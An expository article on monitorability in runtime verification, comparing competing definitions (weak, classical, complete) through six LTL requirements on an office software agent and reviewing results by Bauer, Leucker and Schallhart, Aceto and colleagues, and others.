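# Monitorability of temporal requirements and its competing definitions

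## Requirements, traces and verdicts

Runtime verification is a way of checking a computer system while it runs. An engineer writes a requirement in a formal language, and a tool turns it into a small program called a monitor. The monitor reads the system's events one at a time and reports when the run has broken the requirement, or when the run is certain to meet it. The requirements in question are temporal, which means that they concern what happens over time and in what order: "no payment before an approval", say, or "every request is eventually answered". Some of them suit this treatment well. Others defeat it however clever the monitor is, and monitorability is the name for what the second kind lacks, though researchers have proposed several definitions of it that disagree about particular requirements. (AI safety writing also uses "monitorability" for how well a model's written reasoning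 reveals what the model is doing, which is a different matter.)

### One run, seen so far

Model checking is related to runtime verification but is older and more ambitious. A model checker determines whether all computations of a mathematical model of the system satisfy the requirement, which is how *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) states the problem. This is usually done before anyone runs the system itself. However, somebody has to supply an accurate model, and the number of states to explore often becomes unmanageable.

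A monitor needs no model of the system. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, explains that a model checker checks whether all of a system's runs belong to the set of permitted runs, while a monitor checks only whether one run does. For most logics, checking one run takes far less computation. It is also possible for a black box, a system whose inner workings nobody can inspect. But the result covers only that run and does not guarantee that later runs will be permitted.

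Testing has the same limitation, since a test suite also covers only some of the possible runs. The closest counterpart to a monitor in testing is a test oracle, a program that checks the system's outputs against what the tester expects. Bauer and colleagues find two differences of emphasis. Testers usually write an oracle by hand, whereas a tool generates a monitor from a requirement. Testers also focus on choosing inputs that exercise the system thoroughly, while runtime verification uses whatever inputs the system receives.

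The difficulty is that a requirement covers a whole run, while a monitor observes only a finite beginning of it. Servers, controllers and software agents have no planned last step, so the theory treats a run as an infinite sequence. If a run does stop, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make it infinite by repeating its final state forever. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue for keeping infinite sequences because the system's behaviour continues after observation stops.

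If a finite-state system returns to an earlier state, it could repeat the same loop forever, and a technique called bounded model checking uses this fact. As Bauer and colleagues point out, a monitor can't. The events it reads usually reveal only part of the system's state, so the system may be in different states at two moments that look identical.

### An office agent and six requirements

Take a software agent that does office work and emits exactly one event at each step:

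- q: it receives a request
- r: it sends a reply
- a: someone gives an approval
- p: it makes a payment
- e: it leaks a secret
- s: it closes its task
- o: anything else

A *trace* is the infinite sequence of events of one run, for instance q a p r s o o o … with o repeating forever. A *prefix* is the finite part observed so far, such as q a p. Before the first event, the prefix is empty. A *property* is a set of traces, and a run meets a requirement when its trace belongs to the corresponding set. The property for "no payment before an approval" contains every trace in which no p comes before the first a. Because that set is infinite, a formula is used to specify it instead of a list.

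The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic, LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). Each formula is true or false at a given position of a trace:

- A letter such as a is true where that event occurs.
- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true at the following position.
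- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later position.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position before that one, starting from now.
- φ W ψ ("until, or forever") is true if φ U ψ is true or G φ is true.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first position, so the formula a on its own means that the first event is an approval. Operators can be nested, as in GF r, which means that from every position there is still an r to come, so replies recur infinitely often.

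Here are six requirements on the agent.

| | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | No payment before an approval | ¬p W a |
| R2 | The task is eventually closed | F s |
| R3 | No leak, and the task is eventually closed | G¬e ∧ F s |
| R4 | Every request is eventually answered | G(q → F r) |
| R5 | The first event is an approval, or replies recur forever | a ∨ GF r |
| R6 | Every request is eventually answered, and no leak | G(q → F r) ∧ G¬e |

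R1 uses W because, with U, an agent that never pays anyone would be in breach if no approval ever arrived. R1 is lenient, since a single approval licenses every payment after it. R4 is also lenient, because the formula does not pair replies with requests and so one reply discharges all the requests before it. R3 has the same form as an example in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019), "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". R5 is a contrived requirement, close to a formula that Amjad and colleagues build as a counterexample. It shows that the first event can change what a monitor is able to determine afterwards.

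### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi supply the two basic notions for describing what a monitor can conclude from a prefix. A prefix is *bad* for a property if no infinite continuation of it lies in the property, and *good* if every infinite continuation does. Any finite extension of a bad prefix is also bad, and likewise for good prefixes.

The monitor outputs "violated" on a bad prefix, "satisfied" on a good one and "inconclusive" on all others. The first two verdicts are called *conclusive*. Bauer and colleagues, who use this three-valued scheme, also call a prefix *ugly* if neither it nor any finite extension of it is good or bad. After an ugly prefix the output stays "inconclusive" forever, so further monitoring is useless. Many prefixes are neither good, bad nor ugly, because they are undecided but a conclusive verdict is still possible.

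R1 and R4 behave very differently on the same observations.

| Prefix | R1: no payment before an approval | R4: every request is eventually answered |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| q o | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| q o p | violated | inconclusive |
| q o a | satisfied | inconclusive |
| q o a p r | satisfied | inconclusive |

After q o, neither a payment nor an approval has occurred, so the next event could decide R1 either way. If it is p, the agent has paid without approval and no later event can undo that, so q o p is bad. If it is a, R1 allows every later payment, so q o a is good, and the payment in the last row does not change the verdict. A monitor for R1 therefore needs only three states, one for waiting and two permanent states that output "violated" or "satisfied". No prefix is ugly for R1, because one more event can decide any undecided prefix.

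That is not a promise that a verdict will come. If the agent emits o forever, the trace meets R1, yet the monitor outputs "inconclusive" at every step. Replace W by U and the same trace breaks the requirement, and the monitor's output is still "inconclusive" at every step. In fact ¬p W a and ¬p U a have exactly the same good and bad prefixes, so one three-state machine serves for both, and no monitor can tell the two requirements apart. (Bauer and colleagues work through a case of the U form, a C++ program that must not spawn a thread before initialisation, and arrive at this machine.)

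For R4, every prefix is ugly, even the empty one, so a monitor is useless from the start. After any prefix, the agent could do nothing but send replies, which would answer every earlier request and meet R4, or it could do nothing but receive requests, which would go unanswered and violate R4. No prefix is therefore good or bad. Amjad and colleagues give this argument for a request and acknowledgement formula of the same shape.

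Suppose a request arrives at step 5 and has had no reply by step 10,000. Something may have failed, but R4 sets no deadline, so a reply at step 10,001 would still satisfy it. Someone who regards the long silence as a violation has a different requirement in mind, one with a time limit.

Formulas like R4 are also common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for the 97 usable LTL formulas in a well-known collection of specification patterns, which Dwyer and colleagues had drawn from a survey of specifications in use for concurrent and reactive systems. For 43 of the formulas (44 by a second count in the same paper), the monitor had a single state and always output "inconclusive". So engineers evidently write requirements of this kind quite often, and such requirements may be sensible for purposes other than monitoring.

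### Why a verdict must be final

If a monitor outputs "violated" after a prefix that is not bad, some continuation of that prefix still meets the requirement. The verdict is wrong if the run takes that continuation. A monitor can rule out such errors only by outputting "violated" on bad prefixes alone and "satisfied" on good prefixes alone. These verdicts never need to be withdrawn, because every extension of a bad prefix is bad and every extension of a good prefix is good.

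Aceto and colleagues start with two postulates for any monitor. It must reach any conclusive verdict after a finite prefix, and it must keep that verdict on every continuation. They add soundness, the condition that a monitor never contradicts the requirement, and derive that a sound monitor can reach a conclusive verdict only on a prefix that already determines whether the requirement holds. An ordinary finite automaton fails the second postulate because it may accept one prefix and reject the next.

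*Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) sets out the two demands that work in runtime verification usually places on a monitor. *Impartiality* requires the output to stay inconclusive while some continuation could still change the outcome. A monitor that always output "inconclusive" would satisfy this, so *anticipation* also requires the conclusive verdict as soon as the prefix determines it. Together they fully determine the monitor's output, which is "violated" from the shortest bad prefix onwards, or "satisfied" from the shortest good one onwards, and inconclusive until then.

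A rival approach, which Bauer and colleagues proposed in other work, gives up finality. Their four-valued scheme replaces "inconclusive" with a presumptive verdict, the one that would be right if the run ended at this point. For R4, the presumptive verdict would be "violated" whenever a request is outstanding and "satisfied" once a reply has come, switching back and forth for as long as the agent works. Amjad and colleagues object that for some requirements the result is close to arbitrary. In their example, a light alternates between on and off and is required to be on infinitely often, so the presumptive verdict depends entirely on whether the light was on at the last observation. Such a verdict might do for a status display, but shutting down an agent or certifying its run requires a final one.

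### Safety, co-safety and liveness

Three classes of property recur in everything written on the subject.

A property is a *safety* property if every trace that violates it has a finite bad prefix. R1 is a safety property because any run that violates it does so at a specific event, the first payment.

A *co-safety* property, which some authors call a guarantee property, is one in which every trace has a finite good prefix. R2 is a co-safety property because the event s settles it.

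A *liveness* property is one that no finite prefix can violate, because every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property. R4 is a liveness property, and so is R2, since an agent that has not yet closed its task can always close it later.

As R2 shows, the classes overlap. A property is co-safety exactly when its complement, the set of all other traces, is safety. A monitor usually cannot confirm that a safety property holds. For the requirement "no leak" on its own, G¬e, the monitor reports "violated" as soon as a leak occurs, but it reports "inconclusive" for as long as the agent runs without leaking, because the next event could always be e.

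Alpern and Schneider, who gave liveness its formal definition, start from an informal description of safety as "nothing bad happens" and liveness as "something good happens". In their account, the bad thing must be irremediable and must happen at an identifiable point. The good thing has no such restriction and may be an infinite collection of events, as when a process must make progress infinitely often. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. This split is explicit in R3 and R6, where the safety part is G¬e, which a single leak violates permanently. The liveness part is F s in R3 and the whole of R4 in R6.

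## The classical test and its two readings

An ugly prefix marks one moment in one run. Researchers disagree about how many such moments a requirement can have and still be called "monitorable".

The oldest definition in this line avoids the issue by admitting very few properties. Viswanathan and Kim counted a property as monitorable only if it is a recursively enumerable safety property, according to *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, the extended version of a 2019 paper by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues. "Recursively enumerable" here means that a program can recognise the bad prefixes, since a monitor cannot use them otherwise. This always holds for LTL formulas, so only safety matters for the office agent, and only R1 of the six requirements is monitorable. The definition seems too strict, because it excludes R2 even though a monitor can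 confirm that the task is closed as soon as s occurs.

### One prefix, some prefix, every prefix

The definition Pnueli and Zaks gave in *PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification via Testers* (2006) counts both verdicts, satisfaction and violation. Hardware engineers write requirements in PSL, the Property Specification Language. A tester is a machine that reads a run and outputs, at every position, whether a formula holds from that position onwards. Pnueli and Zaks explain in *On the Merits of Temporal Testers* that a tester can be thought of as guessing the answer, with later events confirming the guess. On a live run the confirmation may never arrive, so it is natural to ask partway through whether a verdict is still possible.

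Under the classical definition, a property is monitorable after a prefix u if some finite sequence of events v makes uv good or bad. The sequence v may be empty, so a property is monitorable after any prefix that already gives a conclusive verdict.

This describes a pair, a property together with a prefix. R5 (the first event is an approval, or replies recur forever) is monitorable after the prefix a and not monitorable after the prefix o. To say whether R5 itself is monitorable, one has to choose between two readings:

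- Some prefix: there is a u, and a v, such that uv is good or bad. This is *weak monitorability*.
- Every prefix: for each u there is a v such that uv is good or bad. This is *classical monitorability*.

The first reading holds if and only if the empty prefix has a good or bad finite extension. If uv is good or bad for some u, then uv is itself such an extension.

Bauer and colleagues chose the second reading. They call a formula non-monitorable after u if u is ugly, and monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. The two formulations agree because a prefix is ugly exactly when no finite continuation v extends it to a good or bad prefix.

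Aceto and colleagues think Pnueli and Zaks probably intended the first reading. They base this on one phrase in the 2006 paper, which uses "non-monitorable" for a property that is not monitorable after any sequence. The earliest every-prefix definition they could find is the one by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. But the every-prefix reading is more common, and people often credit it to Pnueli and Zaks; Aceto and colleagues give a 2012 paper by Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier as an example. Bauer and colleagues added to the confusion by presenting their definition as following Pnueli and Zaks.

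The matter is still unsettled. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) credits Pnueli and Zaks with introducing monitorability and then uses the every-prefix condition. Amjad and colleagues (2026) report that people often attribute weak monitorability to Pnueli and Zaks, and they call the every-prefix version "BLS monitorability" after Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) cite the number of competing definitions as a reason for building a logic in which to compare them. The phrase "monitorable in the sense of Pnueli and Zaks" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the quantifier.

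### The test by hand

For a short formula, pencil and paper are enough to apply the classical test.

1. Group the prefixes by what they leave open. Two prefixes belong in the same group if exactly the same continuations would complete them to a run that meets the requirement. For R1 there are three groups: neither a nor p has occurred, a came first, or p came first.
2. Set aside the groups whose prefixes are already good or bad.
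3. For each remaining group, look for a finite sequence of events that forces a verdict. One event is often enough.
4. If no sequence turns up, prove that none exists. Take an arbitrary finite extension and exhibit two infinite continuations of it, one that meets the requirement and one that breaks it. If this succeeds for even one group, the requirement fails the test.

An LTL formula always produces finitely many groups, so the procedure ends. An algorithm can carry it out for formulas too long to work through by hand.

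| | Undecided prefixes | Deciding extension | Classical test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | neither a nor p so far | a (satisfied) or p (violated) | passes | passes |
| R2 | no s so far | s (satisfied) | passes | passes |
| R3 | no e so far | e (violated) | passes | passes |
| R4 | all | none | fails | fails |
| R5 | the empty prefix | a (satisfied) | | |
| | any prefix whose first event is not a | none | fails | passes |
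| R6 | no e so far | e (violated) | passes | passes |

R3 (no leak, and the task is eventually closed) has no good prefixes, because a leak can still occur after the task is closed. It passes because of e alone. R4 (every request is eventually answered) fails because, as shown earlier, every prefix is ugly for it.

For R5, checking only the empty prefix is not enough to apply the classical test. Before the first event a verdict is still possible, since an approval would satisfy the requirement at once. If the first event is o instead, the first half of R5 is permanently false, and what remains is GF r, which requires replies to recur forever. After any further finite sequence, r forever would satisfy GF r and o forever would violate it, so no verdict is possible after o. The prefix o is therefore ugly, and R5 fails the classical test. It passes the weak test because the prefix a already satisfies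 it.

R5 is the only one of the six on which the readings disagree, and someone contrived it for that purpose. The specification patterns that Bauer and colleagues tried give some indication of how often the readings disagree on requirements that engineers actually write. The formulas with a single-state monitor fail both tests. In the remaining monitors, Bauer and colleagues found that a verdict could be reached from every state, so those formulas pass both. The two readings therefore classify the whole collection identically. One collection of patterns from the 1990s is limited evidence, but it suggests that the dispute matters more for the theory than for the average specification.

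### Combining requirements

Amjad and colleagues prove that when requirements pass the every-prefix reading, any combination of them using "not", "and" and "or" passes too. The weak reading lacks this technical advantage.

Negation preserves monitorability. A good prefix for φ is a bad prefix for ¬φ, and vice versa, so φ and ¬φ have the same ugly prefixes.

Suppose φ and ψ both pass, and let w be any prefix. To show that φ ∧ ψ also passes, we need to extend w to a prefix that is good or bad for φ ∧ ψ.

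- Since φ passes, some extension wv is good or bad for φ. If it is bad for φ, every continuation violates φ and so violates φ ∧ ψ, and the search is over.
- Otherwise wv is good for φ. Since ψ passes, some extension wvx is good or bad for ψ. If it is bad for ψ, it is bad for φ ∧ ψ.
- Otherwise wvx is good for ψ. It is also good for φ, because it extends wv. So wvx is good for φ ∧ ψ.

Disjunction follows, since φ ∨ ψ is the same as ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ).

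For example, if the requirement is R1 ∧ R2 and the prefix is q o, appending a makes the prefix good for R1, and then appending s makes it good for R2. So q o a s is good for the conjunction.

The second step of the proof needs the every-prefix condition because it applies the test to ψ at wv, a prefix chosen for φ. Weak monitorability guarantees only that ψ has a conclusive prefix somewhere, and that prefix may lie in a part of the tree of runs that φ has already ruled out. Amjad and colleagues give a counterexample that, for the agent, pairs R5, which is a ∨ GF r, with ¬a ∨ GF r, which is satisfied as soon as the first event is anything other than an approval. Both pass the weak test, but their conjunction requires GF r whatever the first event is, and every prefix is ugly for GF r.

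Even under the classical test, an infinite conjunction of monitorable requirements can fail to be monitorable. Let Pᵢ be the requirement "at least i replies". Each Pᵢ passes, because any prefix becomes good after i further replies. A run that meets every Pᵢ contains infinitely many replies, so their conjunction is again GF r, which fails. The proof above extends the prefix once for each conjunct, and with infinitely many conjuncts the extension would never end. So "at least a billion replies" is monitorable and "infinitely many replies" is not, though no one could tell them apart in practice. By negation, infinite disjunctions can fail too. "At most i replies" passes for each i, but the disjunction of these requirements, "replies eventually stop for good", fails.

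### What a pass is worth

If two requirements pass the classical test, their conjunction also passes, but a conjunction can pass even when one of its parts is hopeless. R6 is such a case, and it provides the main objection to the test.

R6 combines R4 with the ban on leaks, G¬e. The only extension in the table that decides R6 is a leak. R6 passes the classical test because a leak could always occur next, and the part of R6 that concerns replies plays no role. An agent that receives one request, ignores it, and emits o forever violates R6, while an agent that emits o from the start and receives no requests satisfies it. Neither agent ever leaks, so the monitor outputs "inconclusive" at every step for both. The classical test guarantees only that a verdict remains possible at every point of the run, and an agent that never leaks will never receive one.

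Bauer and colleagues noticed this consequence with the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, in which several of the letters p, q and r may hold at the same step. A run where p alone holds at every step satisfies it and a run where q alone holds at every step violates it, but the monitor stays inconclusive on both. They contrast this with safety properties, for which a monitor that stayed inconclusive forever would establish that the run meets the requirement, because every violation has a bad prefix that the monitor would have detected. An operator can't watch a run forever, but endless inconclusiveness on R1 would be consistent only with satisfaction, whereas on R6 it would be consistent with either satisfaction or violation.

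The method behind R6 can turn any property into one that passes the classical test. Amjad and colleagues add a new event to the property's alphabet and count the requirement as also met whenever that event occurs. The new property passes because appending the event to any prefix produces a good prefix. In R6 the added event is e, and it forces a violation rather than a satisfaction. R6's pass also relies on an assumption that Bollig states for classical runtime verification, that the system may produce any sequence of events. If the agent could not leak, R6 would reduce to R4 and fail.

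R3 also leaves some violations unreported, since an agent that never leaks and never closes its task gets no verdict. Running separate monitors for G¬e and F s can help, because the second will confirm that the task has closed when it does. Splitting R6 the same way yields a working leak detector, but the monitor for R4 is useless from the first step. It is therefore worth testing each conjunct separately before trusting a pass for the whole requirement.

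The defence of the classical test is that it tells an operator when a monitor can be switched off. In the construction by Bauer and colleagues, a minimal monitor has at most three states that it can never leave, one each for good, bad and ugly prefixes. Once it enters any of them its output is fixed, and running it further wastes resources. An earlier construction by d'Amorim and Roşu merged the good and ugly states because neither can lead to a violation. Bauer and colleagues insist on separating them, since in the good state the run has met the requirement, while in the ugly state no further events can settle whether it does. For R5, an operator who sees o as the first event can stop the monitor there and look for some other way to check the replies. A requirement that passes the classical test never puts the operator in this position, because a verdict remains possible until one is reached.

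This is a fair defence of the test as a rule for when to keep watching, but the objection still holds against anyone who reads a pass as a guarantee of coverage. Stricter guarantees are available for that purpose. Even as a switch-off rule, the test is coarse because it applies to the formula as a whole. An operator with a monitor for R4 can turn it off before the first event. With R6, the operator has to leave the monitor running until a leak occurs. This is right for leaks, but the operator may never learn that the part about replies could have been switched off at the start.

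## Stronger and weaker guarantees a monitor can give

R1 and R6 both pass the classical test, but R1's monitor is more useful. It reports every run that breaks R1, while R6's monitor reports leaks but misses every unanswered request. Aceto and colleagues conclude that monitorability is a spectrum, and that a requirement's place on it depends on how much the operator demands of the monitor. More requirements qualify when the operator demands less.

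### Five levels

In the table, P is the property, u and v are finite sequences of events, and w is an infinite trace. Each level includes the guarantees of the levels above it.

| Level | Condition on P | What an operator may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | none | Any conclusive verdict is correct, but there may never be one |
| Informative (weak monitorability) | some u is good or bad | At least one possible run gets a verdict |
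| Persistently informative (classical monitorability) | every u has an extension uv that is good or bad | A verdict remains possible at every moment |
| Partially complete | every w outside P has a bad prefix (violation-complete), or every w in P has a good prefix (satisfaction-complete) | Every violating run gets its verdict, or every satisfying run does |
| Complete | both halves of the previous condition | Every run gets a verdict |

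Soundness is the only condition that Aceto and colleagues do not relax, but it guarantees little on its own. A program that always outputs "inconclusive" never gives a wrong verdict, so even R4 has a sound monitor.

Aceto and colleagues define the levels by what some sound monitor can do, and the table restates these definitions in terms of prefixes. The translation works because a sound monitor can reach a conclusive verdict only on a good or bad prefix, and every LTL requirement has a finite-state monitor that reaches a verdict on all such prefixes. Some requirements outside LTL need a monitor with a stack. For these, an engineer who saves memory by allowing only deterministic monitors may lose verdicts, so the level depends on the kind of monitor as well as on the requirement.

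Only the step from partially complete to persistently informative in the ordering needs a proof. Suppose P is violation-complete, and take any prefix u. If some continuation of u violates P, the resulting trace has a bad prefix. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so u has a bad extension. If no continuation of u violates P, then u is good. In both cases, u is not ugly. The argument for satisfaction-complete properties is the same with good and bad exchanged.

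### Where the six requirements stand

The quickest way to classify a requirement P is to look at the traces on which a monitor never reaches a verdict. Amjad and colleagues call a trace *unmonitorable* for P if none of its prefixes is good or bad. P is weakly monitorable if at least one trace is monitorable, classically monitorable if every finite prefix can be extended to a monitorable trace, and completely monitorable if every trace is monitorable.

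Partial completeness depends on whether the unmonitorable traces satisfy the requirement. If they all do, every violating trace has a good or bad prefix. A violating trace can't have a good prefix, so it must have a bad one, and the requirement is violation-complete. If they all violate the requirement, it is satisfaction-complete.

| | Runs that never get a verdict | Do they meet the requirement? | Highest level |
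|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | neither a nor p ever occurs | all do | partially complete (violations) |
| R2 | s never occurs | none do | partially complete (satisfactions) |
| R3 | e never occurs | some do | persistently informative |
| R4 | all runs | some do | sound |
| R5 | the first event is not a | some do | informative |
| R6 | e never occurs | some do | persistently informative |

None of the six is complete, but "the first event is an approval" and "no payment among the first hundred events" would be. Amjad and colleagues prove that the complete properties are exactly those that are both safety and co-safety. Because there are only seven kinds of event, each complete requirement also has a fixed number of events within which every run gets a verdict. The undecided prefixes form a tree in which each has at most seven successors. If the tree were infinite, it would have an infinite branch,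 which would be a run without a verdict. The tree for a complete requirement must therefore be finite. This fits a result that Aceto and colleagues cite from their earlier work, that on infinite traces the completely monitorable properties are the ones a modal logic can express without recursion.

Aceto and colleagues also divide the two informative levels by verdict. A monitor for R3 or R6 can reach "violated" from every prefix but can never reach "satisfied", while a monitor for R2 can do only the reverse. For R1, an approval rules out violation and an unapproved payment rules out satisfaction, so neither verdict is reachable from every prefix. R1 still ranks above R3, because catching every violation doesn't require that a violation always be possible.

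### R3 in full

R3 (no leak, and the task is eventually closed) has no good prefixes, and its bad prefixes are exactly those that contain a leak. This was enough for R3 to pass the classical test. Two runs without a leak show why R3 gets no stronger guarantee.

An agent that emits o forever never closes its task, so it violates R3. At every step it could still close the task later, so this violation has no bad prefix, which rules out violation-completeness.

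An agent that emits s and then o forever satisfies R3 without ever reaching a good prefix, and that rules out satisfaction-completeness.

Aceto and colleagues make the same argument about a system whose events are failure, success and recovery. They conclude that a monitor for that property can recognise some satisfactions as well as some violations. The claim about satisfactions looks like a mistake, since a failure could follow any finite prefix.

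R3 has the same good and bad prefixes as G¬e, the ban on leaks alone, so the same monitor works for both. It catches every violation of G¬e, but it misses every violation of R3 in which the agent leaks nothing and never finishes. The guarantee therefore depends on the requirement as well as the monitor, and an operator who knows only which monitor is running can't tell how much to conclude when it reports no violation.

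The separate monitor for F s does not catch those runs. But once it outputs "satisfied", silence from the first monitor is as informative about R3 as about G¬e.

### Weak monitorability and R5

R5 (the first event is an approval, or replies recur forever) shows how little the informative level guarantees. If the first event is anything other than an approval, the monitor can never reach a verdict, and the operator may have no influence over that event.

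Weak monitorability is also not always preserved under conjunction, as the earlier example of R5 and ¬a ∨ GF r shows. If an operator runs a separate monitor for each, the first event always makes one monitor output "satisfied" and leaves the other unable to ever reach a verdict.

If either of two requirements has a bad prefix, that prefix is also bad for their conjunction, so the conjunction passes the weak test. A specification that joins fifty requirements with "and" is therefore weakly monitorable if just one of them can fail on a finite prefix, even if the other forty-nine cannot be monitored at all.

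Amjad and colleagues note that disjunction fails too. Negating the pair above gives "the first event is not an approval, and replies eventually stop" and "the first event is an approval, and replies eventually stop". The first event can refute either one, but no finite prefix can confirm or refute their disjunction, "replies eventually stop".

### Two meanings of "strong"

Amjad and colleagues use "strong monitorability" for the complete level, at which every infinite trace gets a verdict. Other papers use the phrase, as the opposite of "weak", for classical monitorability, which requires that every finite prefix can still lead to a verdict. R1, R2, R3 and R6 are strongly monitorable in the classical sense, but none of the six requirements is in the complete sense. A paper's formal definition shows which sense applies.

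Using the word "monitorable" alone is no safer, because Viswanathan and Kim's definition is not the only one that admits only safety properties. Aceto and colleagues list two others, Schneider's and an earlier one of their own, and a property shaped like R3 is not monitorable under any of the three.

### Runs that may stop unannounced

Using infinite traces assumes that another event will always come. This assumption is easy to miss with the office agent, which emits o even when it does nothing. But a real agent may crash, and from outside a crashed agent can look the same as a slow one. Aceto and colleagues therefore work with traces that may be finite or infinite, and with monitors that get no signal when a run ends. A prefix is then good only if the run would meet the requirement whether it stopped there or continued in any way, and bad only if the run would violate the requirement in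 all of those cases.

If runs can be finite, including the empty run, only two trivial requirements are completely monitorable, the one that every run meets and the one that every run breaks. Suppose a monitor is complete for P. If the empty run meets P, the monitor must output "satisfied" before seeing any event. That verdict is final, so it applies to every run, and since the monitor is sound, every run meets P. If the empty run breaks P, the same reasoning shows that every run breaks it.

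"The first event is an approval" is one of the requirements that drop to a lower level. If the agent crashes on start-up, no approval ever comes and the run violates the requirement, but the monitor stays inconclusive because the approval could still be on its way. The monitor can still confirm every run that satisfies the requirement, so the requirement is at the partially complete level.

When runs may be finite, the six requirements keep their levels and the same events still decide them, provided that stopping with the task open breaks R2 and stopping with a request unanswered breaks R4. But allowing finite runs can also take a requirement from complete to having no possible verdict. "The agent never stops" is trivially true on infinite traces, so it is complete. If the agent may stop, no verdict is ever possible, because any prefix might be the last or the run might go on forever. Aceto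 and colleagues give a version of this example for a system with a single kind of event, which could be a heartbeat. Amjad and colleagues conjecture that allowing finite runs generally makes each class strictly smaller, but leave the details to future work.

The collapse depends on the monitor being unable to detect that the run has ended. If every run is finite and the monitor can detect the end, as in work by Barringer and colleagues that Aceto and colleagues discuss, every requirement is monitorable, because the monitor can evaluate the whole run once it ends. An operator can partly meet this condition by having a supervising process emit an event when the agent's process exits, but the monitor would still miss an agent that hangs without exiting.

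### The definition of Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier

Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier also allow finite runs. Their 2012 paper aimed to replace the classical definitions, which they considered hard to use in practice, with a condition on verdicts. Aceto and colleagues restate this condition as follows.

Under one definition, monitorability depends on which verdicts the monitor may output. The set can be "violated" and "inconclusive", "satisfied" and "inconclusive", or all three. The monitor may output "violated" only if the finite run and all its continuations break the requirement, and "satisfied" only if they all meet it. A requirement is monitorable for a given set of verdicts if every finite run that meets it gets a different verdict from every finite run that breaks it. Falcone and colleagues claimed that the monitorable requirements are exactly the safety properties for the first set,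 exactly the co-safety properties for the second, and the union of the two classes for the third.

Aceto and colleagues found that the claim is false. The condition compares finite runs that meet the requirement with finite runs that break it, so a requirement that no finite run meets passes automatically, whatever verdicts the engineer chose. "Replies occur infinitely often" is such a requirement, since only an infinite run can meet it. It is neither safety nor co-safety, and no monitor can reach a conclusive verdict on it. Their shorter 2019 version adds the opposite counterexample, "the trace is finite", which every finite run meets.

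R4 shows how arbitrary the result can be. A run that stops after a single o satisfies R4, because it leaves no request open, and a run that stops after a single q violates it. Both get "inconclusive", so R4 fails the condition. "Replies occur infinitely often" passes, although a monitor can never reach a conclusive verdict on either requirement. The results differ because the two requirements classify stopped runs differently, which has no bearing on what a monitor could conclude while the run is still going.

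The longer paper by Aceto and colleagues traces the mistake to a lemma whose proof assumes that if no finite run meets a property, or if all of them do, the property must be safety or co-safety. Aceto and colleagues also show that restricting the lemma to properties built from safety, co-safety and "infinitely often" conditions does not save it. For the office agent, let one property contain the finite runs that end in q and the infinite runs with infinitely many q, and let another do the same for r. No finite run ends in both q and r, so no finite run has both properties. The infinite run q r q r … has both, so their intersection is not empty, and it is neither safety nor co-safety. Amjad and colleagues (2026) also treat the claim as false.

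The 2012 paper contains another definition, which uses presumptive verdicts like those in the four-valued scheme of Bauer and colleagues. Every requirement satisfies it because the monitor may withdraw such verdicts later, so it is useless for sorting requirements by what a monitor can settle. Ferguson and colleagues leave four-valued monitorability out of their comparison, partly because they regard it as a minority position.

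### Choosing a level

Aceto and colleagues base the choice of guarantee on what the monitor is for. If it checks that an untrusted component's output meets the conditions a critical component relies on, it has to catch every violation, so the requirement must be violation-complete. For the office agent, R1 and the ban on leaks are violation-complete, but R3 and R6 are not, so the operator needs another way to check for the violations of those two that the monitor can't catch.

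Sometimes the operator needs to know when a requirement has been satisfied rather than violated. A system that releases a contractor's fee when the agent closes the task needs a monitor that detects every satisfaction, so its requirement must be satisfaction-complete, as R2 is.

Aceto and colleagues consider the informative level sufficient for best-effort bug finding alongside testing or model checking, since those methods may catch what the monitor misses. If the monitor takes a lot of resources to run, the persistently informative level is worth requiring even for this use.

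None of the levels includes a time limit. A violation-complete monitor reports each violation after finitely many events, but never before the event that makes the violation certain. For R1, that event is the unapproved payment.

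## Which types of requirement are monitorable

Applying the classical test by hand means sorting prefixes into groups, which soon gets tedious for requirements longer than R6. It would be quicker to tell from a requirement's type whether it is monitorable. Theorists classify temporal properties in several ways, and for some classes a single proof settles monitorability for every member, but belonging to one of the other classes doesn't determine whether a requirement is monitorable.

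### The safety part and the liveness part

Bad prefixes are enough to construct the two parts, one safety and one liveness, into which Alpern and Schneider's theorem splits any property P:

- The safety part S contains every trace that has no bad prefix for P.
- The liveness part L contains every trace in P, plus every trace that does have a bad prefix for P.

Any property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. S contains the traces with no bad prefix for P, and L contains the traces in P together with all traces that have a bad prefix. A trace in P has no bad prefix, so it is in both S and L. Conversely, a trace in both has no bad prefix, so it can be in L only if it is in P. S is a safety property because any trace outside it has a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has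 a continuation in L. If the prefix is bad for P, all its continuations are in L, and if it is not, at least one continuation is in P and therefore in L.

Amjad and colleagues instead prove the theorem by splitting P into the traces that have a good prefix and a remainder that no finite prefix can confirm, and then taking complements. They check the proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

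For R3 (no leak, and the task is eventually closed), the safety part is G¬e, and the construction gives F s ∨ F e as the liveness part. The simpler F s also works, so the split is not unique. For R4 (every request is eventually answered), no prefix is bad, so the safety part S contains every trace and the liveness part L is R4 itself.

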